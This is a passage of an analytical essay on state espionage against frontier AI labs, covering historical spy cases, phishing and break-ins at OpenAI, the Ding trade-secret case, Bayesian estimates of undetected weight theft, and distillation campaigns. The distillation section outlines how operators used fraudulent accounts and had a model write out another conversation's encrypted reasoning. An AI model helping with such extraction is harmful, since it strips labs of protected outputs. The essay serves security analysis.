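The vaccine was valuable but was not a weapon, and the hackers came before it existed, so this case supports premises 1 and 2 together. Vaccine research also became a target within only months. APT29 was an established group that could switch to new victims, while a laboratory that had never expected a foreign intelligence service to target it would have had to build up weak defences.

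The comparison with vaccines is limited because the pandemic made a vaccine's value obvious to every government at once, whereas the value of a new AI model is harder to judge. Beria's doubts about the bomb show that a government can fail to act on good intelligence because it does not believe in the technology.

### Spies nobody remembers

Four well-known cases cannot give a reliable base rate, because people remember the technologies that turned out to matter. Suppose that spies got into 10 of 100 promising projects early, including four of the five that later became important. Someone who studied only those five would conclude that spies arrive early 80% of the time, when the true figure for all 100 is 10%.

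The higher figure may still be the better guide for a project that governments already recognise as important. Frontier AI arguably qualifies, but that depends on what governments believe now, which the historical cases can't show.

Failed operations also tend to be forgotten. Germany tried to build a large spy network in the United States during the war, but the authorities quickly caught most of its members, and neither German nor Japanese spies got into the Manhattan Project. The FBI and the project's security officers also stopped several Soviet attempts. In 1943, for example, they learned of approaches to physicists at Berkeley, put the scientists under surveillance and had some drafted into the army, away from sensitive work. Historians know about these failures because the Manhattan Project is famous. A failed attempt to spy on an obscure project would probably have left little trace.

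Some successful spies are also missing from the known cases. Until 1995 the public knew of only two Soviet spies who had stolen atomic secrets from Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, according to Klehr and Haynes's *Project SOLO and the Seborers* (2019). Newly released Soviet messages, which had been decoded, then pointed to a third, Theodore Hall. The FBI had learned about a fourth, Oscar Seborer, in 1955, but his story stayed classified until 2019, according to the Los Alamos National Laboratory's *The story of Oscar Seborer*. Others are still known only by codenames. Typical delays before discovery are therefore probably longer than the known cases suggest, since those cases exclude spies who were never found.

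The Stasi database avoids part of this problem because it includes useless material as well as successes. Half of its 2,968 informants supplied four items or fewer in total, and most of the economic benefit came from relatively few high-quality items. But the database starts in 1968 and leaves out people who refused to spy, so it cannot show how early the Stasi first tried or how often it failed.

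### How far the cases carry over to AI

The cases make it reasonable to expect spies before a technology becomes dangerous, provided that governments can see its value. They support premise 1 better than premise 2, because only the vaccine case involved an early attempt to steal something other than a weapon. It took months to discover the two known computer intrusions and years or decades to discover many of the human spies. The implications of such delays for today's AI labs depend on the evidence from the labs themselves.

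The Soviet Union had to build an industry before it could use what Fuchs gave it, and East Germany had to manufacture every computer it copied, but a thief who copies model weights has the finished product. A state with enough chips could therefore probably benefit from stolen weights more quickly than the atomic and computer cases suggest.

Stolen weights also lose their value quickly, whereas a 1945 bomb design was still useful to the Soviet Union in 1949. The early spy who matters most to an AI lab is therefore one who stays, as Fuchs did. He began spying in 1941, when the bomb was still a theory, and within about three years he was in the theoretical division at Los Alamos, with access to the details of the weapon's design.

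## Documented attempts on AI labs and what the public record can show

Premise 2 is that a frontier lab's models and methods are already valuable enough to justify a serious effort to steal them. If "serious" means an operation of class OC4 or above, the clearest proof would be a known operation at that level against a lab, but none is public. The known cases were cheaper, lack a proven link to a state, or had other targets.

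| Date | Target | Method | Attribution | What it shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2022 to December 2023 | Google | An engineer copied confidential files | Linwei Ding; a judge found too little evidence that he meant to benefit the Chinese government | A successful theft with no proven state role |
| Early 2023 | OpenAI's internal staff forum | Break-in | A private individual, in OpenAI's view | A successful theft with no known state interest |
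| May 2024 | A small number of OpenAI employees | Emails carrying malware | A suspected China-based group, with no firm link to the government | An attempt, which OpenAI says failed |
| Reported in September 2026 | North American research institutions | Cyber-espionage | A Chinese state group, according to Google | State interest in AI research outside the labs |

### Phishing at OpenAI

In May 2024 a hacking group emailed fewer than ten people, all apparently with direct connections to one leading American AI organisation. Proofpoint, an email security company, described the campaign without naming the organisation. In October OpenAI disclosed that a group known as SweetSpecter had emailed a small number of its employees that May. OpenAI's *SweetSpecter* (2024) includes a picture of the email that Proofpoint supplied, so the two accounts almost certainly describe the same campaign and should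 be counted as one attempt.

The sender posed as a ChatGPT user who needed technical help. Anyone who opened the attachment would have seen a list of apparent ChatGPT errors while the file installed SugarGh0st, a program that lets an attacker run commands on a computer, take screenshots and copy data. OpenAI said its security systems blocked the emails before they reached employees' company inboxes. The group also wrote to employees' personal accounts. OpenAI said the attempts failed, but the blocking it mentioned covered only company email.

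The link to China rests mostly on the malware, SugarGh0st. Cisco Talos, the network company's security research arm, suggested in 2023 that the people using it spoke Chinese. Two of their decoy documents listed a last editor whose name was in simplified Chinese characters. SugarGh0st is a variant of a tool that Chinese hackers have used since at least 2008. One of its early targets was Uzbekistan's foreign ministry, which Talos thought fitted the interests of Chinese intelligence.

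None of this is strong evidence on its own, since anyone can type a false name into a document and the original tool is widely available. Proofpoint found the same traces of Chinese in earlier campaigns but had no further evidence for the attribution. It thought the group probably wanted non-public information about generative AI, but could not tie the campaign to a specific state objective with high confidence. Bloomberg's *OpenAI says China-linked group tried to phish its employees* (2024) notes that China's government has repeatedly denied American allegations of hacking.

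Proofpoint also noted that the campaign coincided with a Reuters report of 8 May 2024 on American plans to restrict Chinese access to generative AI. It suggested that such restrictions might lead hackers aligned with China to target people who have the technology. That fits the East German precedent, but the timing is poor evidence for Proofpoint's suggestion. Proofpoint's list shows that the campaign's files first appeared the same day as the report, so the hackers had almost certainly planned the attack before the report came out. Earlier American restrictions could still have played a part.

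Proofpoint judged the malware unsophisticated and the targeting extremely precise. A few emails and a modified off-the-shelf tool would fit easily within the $10,000 that RAND allows for an OC2 operation. But a well-funded service might well send a cheap email first and save its better tools in case the email fails, so the cost of the first step is weak evidence of how far the group would have gone.

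Proofpoint had seen SweetSpecter target an American telecommunications company, an international media organisation and a South Asian government body. OpenAI also found ChatGPT accounts on the group's infrastructure, whose users asked about software vulnerabilities, attachment names that filters would not block and different wordings for a job recruitment message. OpenAI appears to have been one of the group's many targets, which is roughly what routine interest from a state would look like.

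Proofpoint reported a different kind of phishing in 2026, in which the sender impersonated an Anthropic executive. The messages went to policy experts, not anyone at a lab. They show that someone thought a frontier lab's name would make good bait, but they do not count as an attempt on the lab itself.

### The 2023 break-in at OpenAI

In July 2024 the New York Times reported that a hacker had broken into OpenAI's internal messaging systems in early 2023. The hacker took details of the company's technology from a forum where employees discussed their work, but did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. The hacker therefore obtained algorithmic insights, or at least conversations about them, but not model weights.

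OpenAI's executives believed the hacker was a private individual with no known ties to a foreign government. If they were right, the case is not evidence either way about whether states are trying to break in, but it suggests that a state could have succeeded, since someone with far fewer resources did.

The case is more useful as evidence about secrecy. The executives told their staff in April 2023 but did not tell the public, reportedly because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners. The same reasoning would apply to most thefts of research by a foreign state. The public found out more than a year later, and only because people who knew about the break-in talked to a newspaper.

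### The Google engineer

An employee committed the largest known theft from a frontier lab. Linwei Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. Between about May 2022 and April 2023, he copied more than two thousand pages of confidential material to a personal account, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*.

The files described Google's own AI chips, a network card and the software that joins thousands of chips into a supercomputer. Some of the chip blueprints were meant to give Google an edge over Amazon and Microsoft, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). The trade secrets did not include model weights. Anyone using the trade secrets would still have needed to make or buy a great many chips.

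Within weeks of starting to copy files, Ding was in talks to become chief technology officer of a young Chinese company, and by early 2023 he was founding another, called Zhisuan. He told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* quotes a Zhisuan document from November 2023 on Google's computing platform: "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". Prosecutors said that while Ding was in China promoting the company, an intern used Ding's Google identification card to make it seem that he was at the office. In December 2023, less than two weeks before he resigned, Ding downloaded the files to his own computer.

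In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. The Justice Department called it the first conviction on AI-related economic espionage charges and said he had stolen the secrets for the benefit of China. On 20 August Judge Vince Chhabria upheld the theft convictions and threw out the espionage convictions, because there was too little evidence that Ding knew or intended that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government.

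Judge Chhabria had ruled earlier that the espionage law does not require a foreign government to have sponsored or coordinated the theft, according to Courthouse News. Prosecutors only had to show that Ding knew or intended that the theft would benefit a foreign government, and in the judge's view the evidence did not show even that.

A US judge acquitted former Google engineer Ding of economic espionage, reasoning that nothing at the trial indicated that his colleagues in China were affiliated with the government, or that he intended to give trade secrets to anyone in it (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge*, 2026). The judge said the evidence "merely suggested" that by the last months of 2023 Ding had "developed an intent to make money off the Chinese government". By then he had finished copying the files to his personal account. In an earlier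 order, the judge found "overwhelming evidence" that Ding meant to benefit himself and Zhisuan (summarised in MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial*, 2026).

Prosecutors had pointed to Ding's late 2023 application to a government-sponsored talent programme in Shanghai, in which he wrote that he planned to help China reach an international level of computing infrastructure. The Justice Department also said he had intended to benefit two entities that the Chinese government controls. It is appealing the judge's decision, so a higher court may restore the espionage convictions.

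On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). In October the State Department sanctioned Zhisuan, which it said had knowingly engaged in or benefited from the theft, along with a start-up programme that had given Zhisuan seed money and three companies linked to that programme. China's commerce ministry replied that the country's progress in AI had nothing to do with stolen trade secrets (Associated Press, 2026, *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer*).

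The acquittal doesn't prove that no official was involved. A criminal court asks whether a rational jury could be sure beyond reasonable doubt, and an allegation can fall well short of that standard and still be more likely than not. On the published evidence, though, Ding seems to have been trying to get rich, and the case adds very little support to premise 2.

The Ding case shows how a state could gain without running an operation, which would require an officer to choose a target and risk exposure. A government that offers money and status to engineers who bring home useful skills may attract some who also bring home files. To prevent another theft like Ding's, a lab needs controls on its own employees, whether or not an intelligence service is targeting it. These controls belong to SL3 on RAND's scale, below the levels in dispute.

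### Google's two statements

Google both develops frontier models and tracks hackers around the world, so its reports are some of the best public evidence on what state groups are doing. In February 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) said that during 2025 the team had not observed any direct attacks on frontier models by the state-backed hacking groups or propaganda groups it tracks. The team had seen companies and researchers trying to copy models by querying them in bulk, a form of distillation.

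By September, Google had said in a report on the second quarter of 2026 that attackers ranging from state espionage groups to extortion gangs were increasingly targeting proprietary AI research and models, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Coding Tools Now a Prime Target for Threat Actors, Google Warns*.

The two statements don't show that state attacks went from none in 2025 to a growing number in 2026, because they cover different targets. The February statement was about frontier models, while the September one covered proprietary AI research and models in general, including those of hospitals and armed forces. Both can be true even if state groups treated the frontier labs the same way throughout.

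According to Infosecurity Magazine, the targeting "went beyond AI labs and frontier AI companies" to organisations that use AI in government, the military and healthcare. This implies that labs were among the targets. But the only espionage campaign the magazine describes targeted academic, medical and military research institutions in North America rather than AI labs. A Chinese state group that Google calls UNC6508 went after their proprietary AI research.

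That campaign is still the best public evidence that a state is spending effort on stealing AI research. Google attributes it to a state, which no one has managed to do for SweetSpecter, and American AI research was a specific target. eSecurity Planet's *Google Finds Chinese Hackers Running AI on Compromised Networks* reports that the group had kept its access to some research networks for more than a year. It also reports that suspected members installed a downloadable AI model on their victims' cloud systems, so they evidently find open models good enough for some of their own work.

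A group that can stay inside a military research institution for a year could presumably try the same at an AI lab. It may have chosen universities and hospitals because they are easier to break into. If so, the labs are its next targets, or are already victims without knowing it. But the group may instead have wanted medical and military research and taken the AI work incidentally, in which case the labs may not interest it much.

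The February statement is decent evidence against premise 2, but it is incomplete. Google can watch its own models closely but is much less likely to notice an intruder at OpenAI. The statement also covers only groups Google already tracks, and only their direct attacks on models or AI products, so it might leave out a spy who read a researcher's email.

### No confirmed theft of weights

The International AI Safety Report found no confirmed public case of anyone stealing a frontier model's weights as of December 2025, and none appears to have become public since. RAND counted leaks of Meta and Mistral models, but those happened after both developers had given copies to outsiders.

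Criminals have stolen other organisations' models. Google reported several extortion cases from the second quarter of 2026 in which gangs stole AI models, prompts, source code and research, then threatened to publish them unless the victims paid. SecurityBrief lists healthcare, government, media and technology among the sectors that lost such material.

These thefts became known partly because of who committed them. An extortionist gets paid by threatening to make a theft public, so the victim finds out. A state that has copied a model has good reason to keep quiet, because its advantage lasts longer if the lab doesn't know. Public cases will therefore underrepresent state espionage relative to criminal theft.

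Some people close to the labs are much more confident that spies are inside them than the public evidence alone would justify. Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher, has put the chance that there are spies inside AI labs at 90%. Paul Triolo, an analyst of Chinese technology policy, has criticised the claim. The documented cases do not come close to supporting a figure of 90%, but they do not rule it out, since a competent spy would not appear in them.

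Even if Coxon is right that a lab has a spy, the spy may not have stolen the model's weights. If, for example, there is a 90% chance that a lab has a spy and a 20% chance that such a spy has got the weights out, the chance that the lab has lost its weights this way is 18%. Coxon's claim would be true even if the spy only passed on office gossip for a small fee, which would probably not count as an OC4 operation.

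### How much the missing theft should count

Bayes' rule gives the size of the change that a piece of evidence should make to a probability. Let p be the probability that a state has stolen a frontier lab's weights, as judged before looking at the public record. Let d be the chance that such a theft would have become public, and that someone would have confirmed it, by now. Assuming that nobody confirms a theft that never happened:

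probability of a theft, given that none is public = p × (1 − d) ÷ [p × (1 − d) + (1 − p)]

A reader who thinks there is a 30% chance that a theft has happened, and that a theft would have had only a 10% chance of becoming public, should lower the 30% to about 28% if no theft has been reported. The calculation is (0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7), or 0.27 / 0.97. If a theft would have had a 90% chance of becoming public, the same reader should drop to about 4%.

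| Probability of a theft beforehand | After, if d = 10% | After, if d = 50% | After, if d = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9% | 5% | 1% |
| 30% | 28% | 18% | 4% |
| 90% | 89% | 82% | 47% |

All of these numbers are illustrative. Two people can agree that no theft is public and still disagree about what follows, because they assume different values of d. Someone who says a theft would surely have leaked by now is assuming a high d, while someone who says the lack of a public theft proves nothing is assuming a d close to zero.

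For a theft to be publicly confirmed, the lab or a government has to notice it, someone has to tell the public, and the account has to be solid enough to count as confirmation. If the chances of these steps are 50%, 40% and 75%, the chance of confirmation, d, is 15%. A reader who initially thought there was a 30% chance that a theft had happened would then lower that to 27% after seeing no confirmed case.

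The record gives some reason to keep d low. OpenAI noticed its 2023 break-in but did not announce it. RAND's experts know of state attacks that have not been publicised, and spies in earlier decades went undiscovered for a long time.

There are reasons not to put d near zero, though. Copying terabytes of weights is hard to hide. Many people at a lab would probably hear about a theft, and some would talk, as they did about the forum. The American government also seems keen to publicise cases with a Chinese connection. Google detected Ding's copying and reported it, according to The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand*, and prosecutors made the case public in March 2024, about 22 months after he began. A d between 10% and 40% seems reasonable for a recent theft of weights, which would put the same reader's estimate between 20% and 28%.

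Algorithmic insights are easier to steal unnoticed, so d must be even lower for them, and the absence of a confirmed state theft of insights is very weak evidence that none has happened.

The chance of discovery also grows with time. Suppose a reader starts with a 20% estimate for the chance of a theft in 2023 and the same estimate for 2026. If a 2023 theft would have had a 50% chance of becoming public by now, the lack of any public report should lower the 2023 estimate to 11%. If a 2026 theft would have had only a 5% chance, the 2026 estimate should stay at about 19%. The clean record is therefore mildly reassuring about the early models but gives almost no evidence about the latest ones, which are the most valuable to steal.

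Premise 2 is about effort and not success, so the failed attempts matter too. Here the record has something positive to offer, and the same rule can combine it. Suppose a reader starts at even odds that some state is already making a serious effort against the frontier labs, and makes three guesses about the evidence:

- The 2024 phishing was twice as likely to happen if a serious effort is under way as if none is. That raises the odds to 2 to 1, or 67%.
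- Google had a 70% chance of seeing no direct attacks during 2025 if the effort is real, because it could easily miss them, and a 95% chance if it is not. That lowers the odds to about 1.5 to 1, or 60%.
- UNC6508's interest in AI research was one and a half times as likely if the effort is real. That raises the odds to about 2.2 to 1, or 69%.

Ding's theft and the 2023 break-in barely affect the estimate, since each was about as likely to happen whether or not any state was trying. The calculation also treats the three pieces of evidence as independent, which probably overstates their combined weight. With these guesses, the public record raises a reader's estimate from 50% to 69%, a modest shift that different guesses could cancel out or double.

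### What would count against premise 2

Several possible findings would count against premise 2, either by lowering d or by testing the claim in some other way. If no such finding were possible, a sceptic would be right to object that the premise can't be disproved, since its defenders could treat any spies discovered as confirmation and explain a lack of discoveries as good concealment.

The most informative evidence would come from a thorough search. Investigators who know the methods of state hackers could examine the networks of several frontier labs, going back years, and publish what they found. If they found criminals and careless employees but no trace of a foreign intelligence service, we should be much less confident in premise 2. An ordinary audit that found no trace would be much weaker evidence, because it would probably miss state hackers.

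Labs could also set traps by planting a fake document about a secret training method, or a fake set of weights, that sends an alert whenever someone opens it without a good reason. Suppose that several labs did this for two years and that the traps would have caught a serious effort 60% of the time. If nobody touched them, a reader who initially put the chance of a serious effort at 50% should lower it to 29%. The labs would have to report the result whatever it was, because outsiders can learn nothing from the silence of a lab that announces only its catches.

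A legal duty to disclose intrusions would make the absence of reports stronger evidence that no theft has occurred. Suppose labs had to report any theft of weights within a few months, and this raised d, the chance that a theft becomes public, to 80%. A reader who initially put the chance of a theft at 30% would then lower it to 8% if no report appeared. The duty would help less with thefts that labs fail to notice.

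The most direct evidence would come from the attackers' side, but it tends to arrive late. A defector or leaked instructions might show that an intelligence service ranks AI labs well below chipmakers and defence ministries. Google's reports could provide weaker evidence. If over the next few years they described many state attacks on chip companies and universities and still none on a frontier lab, the best explanation might be that states don't think the labs are worth the effort.

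Comparing Chinese and American models would be a poor test of whether spies are stealing from American labs. Chinese developers might keep falling behind despite thefts because they lack the chips to use what was stolen, or they might keep pace through good research alone.

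## Distillation campaigns and whether they count as state espionage

American AI labs say that Chinese companies sent millions of questions to American models through disguised accounts, then trained their own models on the answers. These campaigns are the largest documented efforts to take capabilities from American labs, and they involved no break-in. They are hard to use as evidence for premise 2, because the accused are all companies, not intelligence services.

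### How the campaigns worked

Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China. Developers there can get it from resellers who open thousands of accounts with false names and fake or stolen payment cards. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes one network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with ordinary customers' requests. When the company banned an account, a new one took its place.

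The most useful part of a model's output to copy is the reasoning it writes out before it answers. Labs usually hide this reasoning or show only a summary. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes an attempt in July 2026 to obtain the full version. OpenAI gives customers the reasoning in encrypted form, and the customers' software sends it back with the next request. The operators took encrypted reasoning from one conversation and asked a model in another conversation to write it out in plain text. They did not break the encryption or get into a database. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* reports that independent researchers had successfully used a similar trick against OpenAI, Anthropic and Google earlier that month.

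### The figures and who supplied them

The American government made its own accusation on 8 September, when the NSA, the FBI and the civilian cybersecurity agency CISA named six companies in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026).

| Who gave the figure | Model copied | Who they accused | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|
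| Anthropic, February 2026 | Claude | DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax | Over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts |
| Google Threat Intelligence Group, February 2026 | Gemini | Nobody by name | Over 100,000 prompts in one campaign |
| Anthropic, September 2026 | Claude | Alibaba | Over 151 million exchanges from May to July |
| NSA, CISA and FBI, September 2026 | Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok | Alibaba, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, StepFun and Z.AI | Billions of tokens since at least late 2024 |
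| OpenAI, September 2026, as Tom's Hardware reported | OpenAI's models | People associated with Moonshot, for part of the activity | 16,000 requests from over 4,000 users |

The rows use different units and periods, so their sum would be meaningless. Anthropic's two figures cover different companies, so they don't show that copying grew ninefold.

*Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, cites an estimate that the 16 million exchanges contained 150 billion to 400 billion tokens. Epoch AI estimated that DeepSeek fine-tuned its R1 model on 6.4 billion. If Alibaba's exchanges were about as long as those 16 million, they contained 1.4 trillion to 3.8 trillion tokens. At a hypothetical average price of $5 per million tokens, they would have cost $7 million to $19 million, which is around RAND's $10 million limit for an OC4 operation. Shared subscriptions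 and stolen access keys would have lowered the actual cost.

The accusers have a commercial interest in these claims because they compete with the companies they accuse, and copying is a flattering explanation for why cheaper rivals are catching up. Anthropic used its February post to argue for export controls on chips and was still urging tighter ones in July, as Seth (2026) reported in *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*. Both Anthropic and OpenAI were also preparing to go public, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Accuses Kimi Operator China’s Moonshot AI Of Copying AI Model Reasoning*.

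Outsiders cannot check most of the evidence. Anthropic says it traced the February campaigns through internet addresses and account data, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, but did not publish the data. Johnson (2026) noted in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that OpenAI offered no hard evidence for linking the attack to Moonshot. Moonshot had denied in July that its Kimi K3 model came from distillation.

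The dates in the government's advisory are inconsistent. The agencies said that DeepSeek copied a list of models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. The list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025, while DeepSeek first released R1 that January. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models, but the period they gave still ends before those two models were released.

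Some of the best support for the accusations comes from Chinese sources. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company records and government documents, and NDTV published the findings in *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals*. In one 2024 paper, researchers in Shanghai described using about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 to help train an Alibaba model. Alibaba's own researchers described training smaller models on material from GPT-4. These papers confirm that Chinese researchers trained models on the output of American ones, but not that they used fake accounts or worked at the scale Anthropic alleges.

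### What Washington said about Beijing

The agencies say in their summary that the six companies acted "Likely with Chinese government awareness". In the section on attribution, they say that China's AI sector turned to distillation "Likely with the knowledge of the Chinese government". Both phrases concern what the government knew, not whether it ordered, paid for or organised the copying.

Press accounts sometimes went further. The headline of Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) attributed the attempted theft to the country, although the article described the actions of companies. Officials' awareness is also weak evidence of state involvement, because by September 2026 anyone who followed the news knew about the allegations. Anthropic had named three of the companies in February. The claim would be more significant if the agencies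 meant that officials knew in 2024.

China's commerce ministry replied the next day. It called the accusations groundless and said distillation was a normal commercial practice that American companies also use, according to state news agency Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). The ministry said Washington wanted to protect a monopoly over computing power and data. In the longer version in Global Times' *China rejects US claim of AI distillation*, the ministry also accused American AI companies of putting unfair geographic restrictions in their user agreements, and said the companies had disclosed in their own research reports that they had distilled Chinese models.

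The ministry is right that distillation is common, as the agencies and Anthropic both acknowledge. But its statement did not address the alleged use of false identities and stolen payment cards, which is not normal commercial practice.

### Three readings

The campaigns can be read as espionage by proxy, with companies collecting American capabilities for the state. CNAS thought the campaigns were "possibly coordinated", partly because three companies seemed to use similar methods. It also noted that the Chinese military and security services use DeepSeek's models. In written testimony to a House committee in April 2026, Mahmood called China's methods of taking AI technology "inherently escalatory" and argued that, at their most extreme, they involve substantial support from the national security services.

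A simpler explanation for the similar methods is that the companies used the same resellers. Anthropic found requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi passing through accounts that Alibaba was using. Military use of a model is also weak evidence of who ordered the copying, since armies everywhere buy from private companies.

Anthropic's September report contains stronger evidence against state control. Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their customers' requests to Claude and returned Claude's answers as their own. As a result, a user probably linked to the Chinese military sent an American company surveillance footage from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu, some of them outside military facilities. The two companies also passed on requests from engineers building a case management system for a Chinese police force. An intelligence service running the operation would be very unlikely to have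 allowed this.

Another reading is that the companies copy for profit and the state tolerates it. Reuters found that Chinese government documents encourage distillation as a way to spread cheap AI through industry, but do not tell companies to distil American models. When American officials raised the subject at talks in Chengdu in July, Chinese regulators defended the technique. The regulators said they were open to acting against theft of intellectual property, but made no firm commitments. According to one person familiar with the discussions, Chinese developers have since asked their regulator how to tell ordinary use of foreign models from organised collection, which they would have less need to ask if they were working under orders.

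On the third reading, the campaigns are a breach of contract, not theft. The labs sell answers, and their terms restrict what a customer may do with them. Reuters states that distillation is not illegal. Google calls unauthorised distillation both a breach of its terms and a form of intellectual property theft. Just Security quotes Dmitri Alperovitch, a co-founder of the security company CrowdStrike, calling it "theft via distillation". CNN reports that the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, threatened sanctions for campaigns that "cross the line into IP theft", which implies that some do not. Using a stolen card to pay for the answers is a crime against the card's owner, however the law treats the answers themselves.

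The contract reading is compatible with either of the others because it concerns what the companies did wrong, not who was behind them. For example, an intelligence service could run an operation that violated only a user agreement.

### Evidence that would separate them

Strong evidence of espionage by proxy would include instructions from a ministry or intelligence service naming particular models or skills, state payments for the accounts, or proof that the companies gave the collected answers to a military laboratory. The choice of questions is weaker evidence. Most of what Anthropic saw concerned coding, reasoning and the use of software tools, skills that any AI company would want in its products. DeepSeek also had Claude write answers to politically sensitive questions that would get past censors, but a Chinese company needs such answers to stay in business in China.

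Anthropic says that Z.AI (which it calls Zhipu, the company's Chinese name) targeted the hacking skills of American models before releasing its GLM-5.3 model. Those skills are closer to what a spy might want, but companies also buy them to test their own defences, so even this campaign doesn't clearly count as state espionage.

If Beijing refused to punish anyone, that would fit both the proxy reading and the tolerance reading, because a government would protect its companies in either case. If officials instead saw good evidence that a company had used fake accounts and fined it, both readings would become less likely. A court ruling could settle whether distillation is theft under one country's law, but it might not reveal anything about the state's role.

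The public evidence best fits commercial copying that the companies' government tolerated. This explains why the companies worked so hard, why they were careless with their government's data, and why the American agencies claimed only that the government was aware of the copying.

### What the campaigns imply for stealing weights

If that is right, the campaigns support premise 1 more than premise 2. They show that well-run companies will work hard to copy what American models can do today. A government that hears this from its leading developers has good reason to think the models are valuable, but it has not necessarily told its spies to get them.

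Distillation also weakens one motive for theft, because a state gains less from stolen weights if its companies can already build models nearly as good. Google's threat team similarly says that attackers seeking advanced technology used to break into companies, but no longer need to for many AI services. The four-month gap that Epoch AI reports between open models and the frontier probably already reflects some distillation, since several of the companies accused of it publish their weights.

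Labs are now trying to stop distillation, which could strengthen the motive for espionage again. Z.AI planned to release its next flagship model in November 2026 but missed the date, partly because American safeguards against distillation had improved, according to a source cited in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

Suppose such safeguards widen the gap from four months to six. With the invented numbers from the expected-value test and a month's lead worth $100 million, the expected net gain from an OC4 operation doubles from $20 million to $40 million. The state would do better to send an OC5 operation once a month's lead is worth about $410 million, down from about $620 million. A lab that gets better at blocking distillation may therefore also need better protection for its weights.

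Copiers who are blocked may look for an easier target before they attempt a break-in. When the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable model spoiled Z.AI's attempts to copy its hacking skills, Z.AI's staff switched to an older Claude model and to another American lab's best model, because they thought those were less protected. This kind of switching would delay any move to theft until most labs had similarly strong protections against copying.

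Distillation uses the American lab's computers to produce the answers, whereas a thief has to run a stolen model on its own hardware. An American rule that took effect on 19 November restricts Chinese companies' access to advanced chips in overseas data centres. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that blocking distillation mostly affects the later refinement of models, while losing remote computing power would hit the large training runs that come first (Lin, *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models*). Stolen weights would let a developer skip those runs. The chip rule could therefore make theft more attractive to a developer that has enough chips to run a frontier model but not enough to train one.

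Outsiders cannot distil a model they cannot query. Anthropic saw no attempts to distil its Mythos models, which were not open to the general public. That may be because the copiers lacked access, so it is not good evidence that they lacked interest. Unreleased models, training methods and company plans remain reasons to break in, however cheap distillation becomes.

Distillation is a fair argument against protecting the weights of released models early, since a rival may get much of what it wants without stealing them. But distillation cannot reproduce everything a leading model does, and safeguards against it are improving. The case for protecting weights early is strongest for models a lab has not yet released.

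## Why security rules follow dangerous capability, and which came first

The leading labs' safety policies mostly require stronger protection for model weights when a model can do more harm, regardless of how much a foreign intelligence service may want it. Anthropic describes its policy as "if-then" commitments that require stricter safeguards once a model crosses a dangerous-capability threshold. Most of the good reasons for writing the rules this way would still apply if spies were already trying to break in.

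### The case for matching security to harm

A security measure benefits the public only if the theft would have hurt someone other than the lab:

public benefit = reduction in the probability of theft × public harm from a theft

In a hypothetical example, a security measure cuts the chance that a model is stolen from 20% to 5%. The measure is worth $15 million to the public if a thief could use the model to do $100 million of public harm, and $15 billion if the thief could do $100 billion. If the measure costs the lab $1 billion in slower work, the public has good reason to demand it only for the more dangerous model.

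Stealing a harmless model mostly hurts its owner, who can decide how much to spend on protecting it, as with any trade secret. In a statement on open models, Anthropic called those without dangerous capabilities "a public good". If releasing such a model helps the public, the theft of a similar one is hardly a public emergency, although a thief who keeps the model private doesn't share the benefit. RAND's 2024 report excluded models whose weights are not critical to secure, so it does not support tightening security for every model.

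Strict security also slows research. In November 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced that the company had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, partly to protect its weights better. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Amodei called this a substantial delay, because leading American labs are often only a few months apart and Chinese models are generally six to twelve months behind American ones. Six weeks is between 12% and 23% of that gap with China.

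The six weeks also went towards alignment work (training the model to act on human values), so security accounts for only part of the delay. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date. It also reports that the company's share prospectus had warned investors that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors.

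Delaying work to add security can shrink a lab's lead by more than the expected loss from theft. If a theft has a 10% chance of happening and would wipe out four months of lead, the expected loss is about 12 days, much less than a six-week delay. This comparison somewhat understates the value of security, since the new protections should cover later models too.

Capability is also easier to observe than attacker interest. A lab can test its own models and a regulator can check the tests, but neither can see which targets a foreign intelligence service prioritizes. A rule based on interest would depend on how someone interprets phishing emails and classified warnings, and a lab might dispute that interpretation for years.

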